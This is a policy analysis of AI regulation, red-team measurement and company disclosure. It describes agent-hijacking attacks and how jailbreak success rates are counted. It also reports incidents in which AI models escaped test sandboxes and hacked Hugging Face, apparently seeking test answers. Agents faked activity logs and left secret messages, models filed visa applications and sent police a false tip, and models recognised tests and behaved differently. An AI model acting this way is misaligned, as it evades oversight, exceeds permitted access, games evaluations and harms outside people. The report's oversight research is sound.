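The attorney general published draft rules in October 2026 and said he would at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least 12 months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

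Other states also rely on notice and appeals rather than testing. Illinois has banned discriminatory use of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), but it doesn't prescribe a bias test. California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, give employers an indirect reason to test for bias. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that businesses must normally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. They can skip this for a tool that only assesses whether an applicant can do the job, if the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on that exception would want evidence that its tool meets these conditions.

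### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The Act's high-risk uses include analysing CVs, grading exams and assessing loan applications. Before selling a system for such a use, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. It must also examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The provider chooses the measures, so one company might use the four-fifths ratio while another compares error rates. For most of these systems, the provider also certifies its own compliance.

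Employers and other users must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Under the Act, anyone who turns a general model into a hiring tool takes on the provider's duties, whereas Colorado leaves this case mostly to the employer.

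None of these duties applies yet. This year's amendments moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to allow time to finish the technical standards. Existing European equality law still applies.

The amendments also made testing easier. Companies need to know people's ethnicity to compare outcomes across ethnic groups, but European privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extend the legal basis for using it to detect bias.

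### The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act

A bill in Congress would impose a European-style duty to test and allow lawsuits. Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, in December 2025. It would ban algorithms that cause an unjustified disparate impact in important decisions, including those about jobs, housing, credit, health care and policing.

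LegisLetter's *H.R. 6356* describes a bill that would require a company to assess whether an algorithm could plausibly cause harm before using or selling it. If so, the company would have to hire an independent auditor for a full evaluation. Companies using the algorithm would then repeat an impact assessment every year. The Federal Trade Commission and the states could enforce these duties, and individuals could sue, according to AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*.

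The first step has the same weakness as New York's law, because a company that finds no plausible harm avoids the auditor. The threat of private lawsuits would make a careless answer riskier. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB6356*, and will expire in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

### Should one law cover both discrimination and catastrophic risk?

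The best argument for a single law covering both discrimination and catastrophic risk is that both increasingly involve the same few models. If hundreds of employers screen applicants with tools built on one model, a bias in that model could shut the same people out of most of the jobs they apply for. No single employer's audit would reveal this pattern, and only the developer could fix the bias. A developer that already has testers, a safety framework and a channel for reporting incidents could add paired-CV tests fairly cheaply. Supporters can also point out that discrimination harms people today, and that a law limited to catastrophes would leave those people waiting for protection.

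Those who prefer separate laws can reply that the two subjects need different experts and different rules on secrecy. Applicants should be able to read a bias audit, while a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen should stay confidential. The user of a hiring tool also needs to keep checking it long after the developer has finished testing the model.

Supporters of separate laws for discrimination and frontier safety also have a political argument. Biden's executive order covered both subjects, so Trump cancelled both when he revoked it. Colorado's discrimination law failed before it took effect, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which don't cover discrimination, have survived. These are only a few cases, and Colorado's law would also have burdened far more businesses, so its subject may not be why it failed. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk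 systems without changing those for frontier models, so a single statute can work if its parts can be changed separately.

In the United States, separate laws look safer for now, because Republicans and Democrats disagree much more about disparate impact than about biological weapons. But a narrow frontier law can still interfere with civil rights law. Under the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause, a state could require every employer to audit its hiring software but could not require the developer of the underlying frontier model to test that model for bias.

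## How much can a red-team result tell a government?

Red-team results are much harder to check than bias audits. Anyone can recalculate a bias audit's impact ratio from the number of applicants and the number selected in each group. Red-team figures for the same model can differ greatly depending on who attacks it, for how long, and what they count as a success.

### What goes into a success rate

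Suppose a developer reports that 2% of attacks on its new model succeeded. To decide whether to act on this, an official would need to know:

- the threat model, which describes the attackers the testers imitated, what those attackers want and what resources they have
- how skilled the testers were and how much time they had
- what access they had, such as the public product or a version without its filters
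- the rule for counting a success, including how many attempts the testers could make and who judged the answers
- which version of the model and its safeguards they tested

The success rate that a red team reports can change greatly with the testers' skill alone. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website. CAISI tested an agent that ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

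Both tests used the same model. It resisted the old attacks much better than the previous version did, so a report limited to those attacks would have shown a real improvement but left out a bigger weakness.

CAISI also varied the number of attempts. Across five kinds of malicious task given to the agent, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, almost no attack would fail 25 times in a row, but about a fifth did. Repetition therefore helps an attacker a lot in some cases and not at all in others.

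The five tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. NIST points out that the average success rate doesn't show this range. A low success rate for stealing files might still deserve more attention than a high one for sending the harmless email, so an official would want a separate figure for each task.

### Why two rates may not be comparable

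Officials may want to use attack success rates to compare developers or to check whether a new safeguard has helped. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many such comparisons are unsound. Their main example comes from a published study of attacks on Meta's Llama 2. That study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival.

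For its own method, the study collected 392 answers to each harmful request and counted a success if the highest-scoring one was harmful. For the rival, it looked at a single answer. Suppose a harmful request has only a 1% chance of working each time. The chance of at least one success in 392 tries is:

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98, or 98%

The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years in one group and three years in the other.

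Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much an attacker could achieve through repetition alone. An earlier study had sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model and reported that 31% succeeded on the first try. When Chouldechova's team collected 50 answers to each of the same requests, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 specialised attack methods in the earlier study had scored 88%. The two teams used slightly different programs to judge the answers, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent power of sophisticated attacks may come from repeated attempts.

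The judge can distort a comparison too. Testers often use another AI model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and it makes mistakes. Suppose attacks on two models really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For model A, it catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. For model B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured success rates are:

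Model A: (0.76 × 0.5) + (0.16 × 0.5) = 0.46

Model B: (0.90 × 0.5) + (0.30 × 0.5) = 0.60

Model B looks considerably more dangerous, although the two models are equally vulnerable. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often mistook one Claude model's safe answers for harmful ones but rarely made that mistake with other models.

The test requests may not be harmful. One study reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on two OpenAI models, and treated this as a failure of OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two would clearly comply with it, and the other seven were borderline.

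All this makes it hard to set a legal limit on the attack success rate. A developer could meet the limit by using old attacks, allowing only one attempt at each, and choosing a lenient judge. Even in China, which sets fixed pass rates, providers write the test questions.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the testers make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for the testers to have missed it. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

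(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000

At 95% confidence, then, the test can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 in 1,000. If people use the model 100 million times, that would mean about 100,000 failures. More testing lowers the limit, but slowly:

| Attempts without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
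| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

If a human tester needed ten minutes per attempt, three million attempts would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year. Software can make that many attempts much faster, but then a program also has to judge the answers. If that program wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, people would have to check about 30,000 false alarms, and they would never see the harmful answers it missed.

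The attempts also have to be independent. Testers might reach 3,000 by trying 30 kinds of attack and rewording each one 100 times. If rewording never changes whether an attack works, they have made only 30 independent attempts, and the upper limit is about 1 in 10.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes future uses are drawn at random from the same pool as the tests. This may be roughly true of ordinary users who come across a failure by accident, if the tests resemble what those users ask. But attackers look for the weakest point and keep trying. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They may then refine the attack until it works most of the time and share it, so the failure rate in actual use can rise sharply even if the model stays the same.

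Developers can make this harder by blocking accounts that send many suspicious requests. They can't do so once they publish a model's weights, because anyone can then run the model privately and try as often as they like.

Red teams also try to imitate determined attackers, which is their main advantage over a random sample. But Sinha and colleagues note that testers often don't know how to look for failures that appear only in rare or critical situations. Recent models also often recognise tests and change their behaviour, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report (cited in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). This makes test results weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

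### What governments have published

CAISI also tests American models, but most of the evaluations of individual models it has published since 2025 are of Chinese ones. Anyone can download the weights of these Chinese models, so CAISI can test them without the developer's cooperation.

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow an attacker's instructions. NIST's announcement doesn't give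 the rates behind that ratio, which could be 1% and 12%, or 8% and 96%.

In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says the report showed "American AI dominates". The evidence for DeepSeek's weakness is strong, because a common technique was enough to expose it, but there is much weaker evidence that the American models are secure. Their developers may have trained them against that technique, and the success rate of attacks on Claude rose from 11% to 81% when testers designed attacks for it. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran model weights locally instead of using the vendors' services. The DeepSeek results therefore apply to the models themselves and not to any extra filters in the company's own app.

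A model can look more capable when its developer chooses which results to report. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, tested this later model's capabilities and was not a red-team exercise. It found that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI had committed to its set of tests before it saw the results. On a public software engineering test, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On an unpublished test that CAISI had built, they scored 44% and 78%. The scores DeepSeek reported may have been accurate, and CAISI reproduced one of them to check that it had set up the model correctly. But a developer can choose tests that suit its model, as the three US state laws allow, and models may have seen the answers to public tests during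 training.

CAISI isn't neutral either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page that describes CAISI under its new official name, lists helping to secure "U.S. dominance" of international standards among the center's tasks. Committing to tests in advance and publishing the settings and margins of error still help readers trust its results. Keeping some tests secret stops developers from training on them, but also prevents outsiders from repeating the work. Involving a second government can partly address this. CAISI and the AI Security Institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

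The largest of these exercises was a public competition hosted by Gray Swan, an AI security company. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, an average of about 19,000 per model. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

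Every model failed the test, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, which gives an official some basis for deciding which ones to worry about. More capable models were not consistently more secure. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were also particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. This makes the ranking more believable, because it doesn't depend only on how much effort participants put into attacking each model.

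### Reassurance without information

Critics of red-teaming can argue that it often reassures people without informing them. A red team may report no problems because the model is safe or because the team was careless, and a careless team costs less. A developer can cite the report to regulators, customers or a court, and officials may put off stricter measures because someone has tested the model.

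Vishwarupe and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, describe an "evidential inversion" in AI safety, in which the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to check. Researchers who report a score on an ordinary image-recognition test usually publish the code and the test set, but a developer that says outside testers found its model gave no serious help with biological weapons almost never publishes the testers' protocol or explains what it would count as serious.

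Vishwarupe and colleagues use the April 2026 release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as their example because it was among the most open releases of its time. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute did its own evaluation. But important parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify.

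Red-teaming can still show that a danger is present, even though it can't show that one is absent. Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about testing software for bugs. A single reproducible success is enough to show a danger, and the statistical problems above don't affect it. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that their criticism doesn't apply to red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof".

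Government testers have found dangerous flaws in AI systems. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers knew of two flaws in one of its agents but thought that nobody could exploit them. Researchers then found a way to exploit them that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. The AI Security Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities when it tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tests can also reveal dangers that nobody set out to measure. The AI Security Institute discovered that AI agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

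Officials should therefore treat good and bad results differently. A serious failure can justify a fix, a delay or an order to restrict the model. A good result mainly shows how much work the testers did without finding a problem. If ten specialists with full access fail to get past a model's safeguards in six weeks, an amateur will probably fail over a weekend, at least until somebody publishes a new technique. But the result is a poor guide to what a foreign intelligence service could do in a year.

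A red-team test that finds no dangerous abilities is more reassuring if the testers removed the model's safeguards first. If the model can't help specialists with a dangerous task even then, jailbreaking it won't make it able to. But the testers may have failed to bring out an ability the model already has, and further training or better tools could add one later.

### What better reporting would improve

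Some improvements would be easy to make. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define success ambiguously and omit the calculation from the code they publish. Other researchers usually can't correct this afterwards unless the testers logged their attempts in detail. A law could require developers to record every attempt, the full answer and the judge's decision, and to show these records to officials on request. Officials could then recount the results under a single rule. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and type of attack, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest repeating the whole session several times.

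Other problems arise before testing begins. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming, none of which reported a "pre-engagement" stage. In computer security, testers use this stage to agree with their client on the targets, the limits and the attackers they will imitate. If testers write down a threat model in advance, it is harder for a developer to dismiss an embarrassing successful attack later as out of scope.

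Secrecy is harder to deal with. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure:

1. If publication is safe, the developer publishes everything that others need to repeat the test.
2. If it isn't, approved reviewers see the evidence in confidence, and the public gets a summary of the methods and results with reasons for the redactions.
3. If even confidential review is impossible, the developer can describe the test but can't use it to claim that the model is below a danger threshold or safe enough to release.

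This rule was written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but a regulator could adopt it too. Its third level is the most useful, because a developer that withheld its evidence would lose the right to rely on it.

The US government has started to write standards, all of them voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistical methods, and Executive Gov reports that it highlights statistical models that can measure uncertainty more precisely. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft set of common terms for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, which could help testers describe their threat models consistently.

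CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, but on the 24th it released another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It concerns how much a model adds to what people can already do ("SI" means AI). The most direct way to measure this uplift is to give one group the model and a similar group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compare how well they do. This comes closer to what officials want to know than a jailbreak rate does, because a model that answers a forbidden question may still give no real help.

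Standards can also go out of date. Requiring every developer to run the same published attacks would make the results comparable, but developers would train their models to resist those attacks, and scores would improve faster than security. CAISI's hijacking experiment shows how large the gap between scores and security can be. A good standard would include both a fixed set of attacks, so that results can be compared, and a period in which skilled testers can try anything. It would also require developers to report the hours and attempts spent on both.

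## Do companies test and report as they promise or as the law demands?

Leading AI companies have promised since 2023 to test their models and share what they find, and since January 2026 California has required the largest of them to publish safety frameworks and test summaries. Most evidence on whether they have kept these promises and followed the law comes from the companies' own documents.

### The promises of July 2023

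In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The first commitment was "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", covering weapons of mass destruction, hacking, autonomous control of systems, harm to society and national security. The second was to share information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards.

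The July version of the White House commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company slightly behind its rivals could therefore have kept releasing models without having to red-team them. For companies that signed in September, the White House changed the benchmark to each company's own most advanced model. The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises.

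Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

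OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple came last at 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, which is impossible with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds.) They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. The best average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but many companies got those points automatically because they don't make such models.

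Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House's list. They were also the only companies to earn points for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with what is now CAISI.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything. Major developers had also answered the Commerce Department's confidential survey in January 2024, but those answers could not earn them points. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual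 exploitation.

### Grades for safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined companies' promises in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so much of the gap isn't due to missing science. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has listed, which is one of the main reasons to have a red team. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Without such a statement, outsiders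 can't tell which test results would lead a company to withhold a model.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may not reflect practice. Their method gives a company that breaks a strong promise a better grade than one that keeps a weak promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a questionnaire as well as public documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven experts grade nine companies in July 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Five of the companies answered the questionnaire. Their answers cover some things that public documents leave out, but the experts had to trust that they were accurate.

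OpenAI ranked highest for risk assessment, largely because it ran a broad set of evaluations and worked with several outside testers. Within weeks of 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's models had escaped from one of those evaluations and broken into another company's systems. The incident shows that such grades are little guide to how safely a company runs its tests. It doesn't show that OpenAI's grade was wrong, since only a company that tests for hacking can have a hacking test go wrong.

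### What companies published under SB 53

Many companies already had frameworks when SB 53 took effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, out of the 20 that had signed the Seoul commitments. California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, according to the text quoted by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

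The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also found that xAI's evaluations had "gaping holes", with no data on whether its models could do AI research. SB 53 probably allows that gap, since developers choose their own tests.

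Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published no full framework. They may not have broken the law, because the duty to publish one applies only to companies above both the revenue and compute thresholds. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment cited estimates that only a few models had passed the compute threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI. California doesn't register developers, so outsiders have to guess which ones the law covers.

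SB 53 also requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether a reader could have learned what had changed from the company's own account of the revision. The companies did not mention 30% of the 392 material changes in revisions that came with such an account. For another 34%, they named the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction.

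Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document, and that companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. For example, OpenAI once committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version made outside evaluation discretionary, and OpenAI did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its list of changes.

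There is no sign that SB 53 has made revisions clearer. Companies left out or only hinted at 60% of the changes in the three revisions completed before January 2026 and 67% in the five completed since. Eight revisions are too few to show that clarity declined. Zhu also used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes, including those to Anthropic's own frameworks, and no second person checked the classifications independently.

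Two cases bear directly on the law:

- xAI revised its framework between December 2025 and June 2026. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened or removed commitments, and found no account of them from xAI. If xAI counts as a large developer, this is hard to square with the duty to publish a justification within 30 days, although Zhu does not accuse it of a breach.
- Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that closely follows SB 53's wording and includes a list of changes, which the law doesn't require. But it removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts them, so readers can't check the list against the texts.

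### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's release report, this was the first launch that the company treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards meant to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

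OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a high cybersecurity rating did not by itself trigger those safeguards. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the release report.

California can punish a company under SB 53 for breaking its own promises, so the case depends on what OpenAI promised. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the company would have complied without those safeguards and benefited from its own ambiguous wording. A regulator could discourage such wording by reading unclear promises against the developer, as courts often do with unclear contracts, but California has not said that it will.

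The issue came up again in July after the escape from OpenAI's hacking test, when some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for models in large-scale internal use (Fortune, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the incident, but by early December there was no public sign that he had sought a penalty under SB 53.

Outsiders know even less about incident reports. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public can't get them through records requests, and even the copies given to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. Until California publishes its first summary, due in 2027, nobody outside the government and the companies can say how many reports the state has received, if any. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if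 anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 show what companies disclosed when their own tests went wrong. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the best-known case. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

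Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and then said publicly that its models were responsible. A spokesperson said OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED gives no date.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity much earlier, in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It's unclear how serious these warning signs were. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The investigation therefore couldn't establish whether OpenAI should have acted in May.

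A Cal OES official told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED adds that the law excludes safety evaluations. But that exclusion covers only deception in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking. METR and Redwood later reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left one another secret messages. California could have treated this as reportable deception if it thought catastrophic risk had materially increased. Their report came out in late August, so the official may not have known about the faked logs.

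Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI also came to think the current law, SB 53, was too weak. In August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Anthropic's hacking tests

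On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January, but the company didn't discover this until August.

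Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR, on more generous terms than OpenAI did. METR gets at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from staff. Anthropic's review had found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and would sometimes take harmful actions to finish a task.

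### Government websites and visa applications

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It said they had accessed only public information. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that Transluce, an outside research lab, had found details of the agents' activities on the open web and alerted OpenAI. Transluce also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its agents' use of the internet and was notifying organisations that might be affected. Huamani and Burke don't say when the visits took place or when OpenAI discovered them.

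The visa case has a clearer timeline, which Curi and colleagues set out. An Anthropic model under test submitted one visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered this and other incidents in late September. It told the State Department on 8 October, and the next day it informed the Super Intelligence Force and published a report. The department had processed none of the applications, and nobody had breached its systems.

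In another of the incidents, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic's report confirmed that case but didn't go into detail about the other agencies. The company has since revised how it runs evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told others | Did a law require a report? |
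|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | June to July | Irregular activity in May; link to the attack in July | Public in July; authorities at an unknown date | Not under SB 53, according to the state; unclear under EU law |
| Anthropic models access outside systems | One in January; dates of the other three not given | Three by 30 July; the fourth in August | Three on 30 July; the fourth in a later report | Apparently not under SB 53; unclear under EU law |
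| OpenAI agents use federal websites | Not given | Not given | Public on 25 September | Apparently not under SB 53 |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | Late September | State Department on 8 October; task force and public on 9 October | Apparently not under SB 53; the federal notice came afterwards |

The companies generally took much longer to notice an incident than to disclose it. Anthropic took more than four months to discover the first visa application, then roughly one to two weeks to tell the State Department. The delay in telling the department might have met California's 15-day deadline but would have missed New York's 72-hour one. Neither deadline would have shortened the four months before discovery, since both run from discovery.

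Outsiders also uncovered much of this. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, Transluce found traces of OpenAI's agents on the web, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would be a mistake, because a company that doesn't search for incidents has nothing to report. Anthropic found its fourth case by searching hundreds of millions of transcripts. When KQED published its article in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta has since disclosed incidents too. Other developers may have disclosed none because they had better controls, ran fewer risky tests or didn't look.

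### Would they have done it without a law?

OpenAI and Anthropic did best on the White House commitments at a time when no statute required red-teaming, and in 2026 they disclosed incidents that SB 53 apparently didn't cover. This suggests that reputation, customers and their staff's concerns already push some companies to test and disclose. If companies covered by SB 53 test more than others, that would therefore be little evidence that the law caused the difference, because it covers the largest developers, which had safety teams before it existed.

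The law might also lead developers to write more documents without doing more testing. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could hire a lawyer to write a better explanation without changing its red team. The fuller frameworks of 2026 could therefore reflect either more testing or better writing.

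A useful comparison would follow companies on both sides of SB 53's revenue threshold, all of which train models above the compute threshold, and measure how much their testing changed after January 2026. Suppose the companies just above $500 million in revenue went from 400 to 600 hours of red-teaming per model, and those just below it went from 300 to 450. The estimated effect of the law would be:

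(600 − 400) − (450 − 300) = 50 hours

The law probably accounts for only 50 of the covered companies' 200 added hours. The comparison group suggests that the other 150 would have been added anyway, perhaps because models had become more dangerous or because the summer's incidents frightened everyone. The EU's rules for frontier models have no revenue threshold, so they should affect both groups, and their effect should largely cancel out. If the covered companies' reports grew much longer while the hours attributable to the law stayed near zero, the law would mainly have produced paperwork.

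Very few companies train models of this size, though, and fewer still are close to the revenue threshold. A company that expects to cross it next year may also start complying early, which would hide part of the effect. Researchers could get more data by comparing how much each company tests for different risks. If testing for catastrophic risks, which SB 53 covers, grew faster than testing for risks it doesn't cover, such as manipulation, the law would be a more likely cause of the growth. But companies might move testers from one kind of risk to the other, so researchers would also have to check whether total testing grew.

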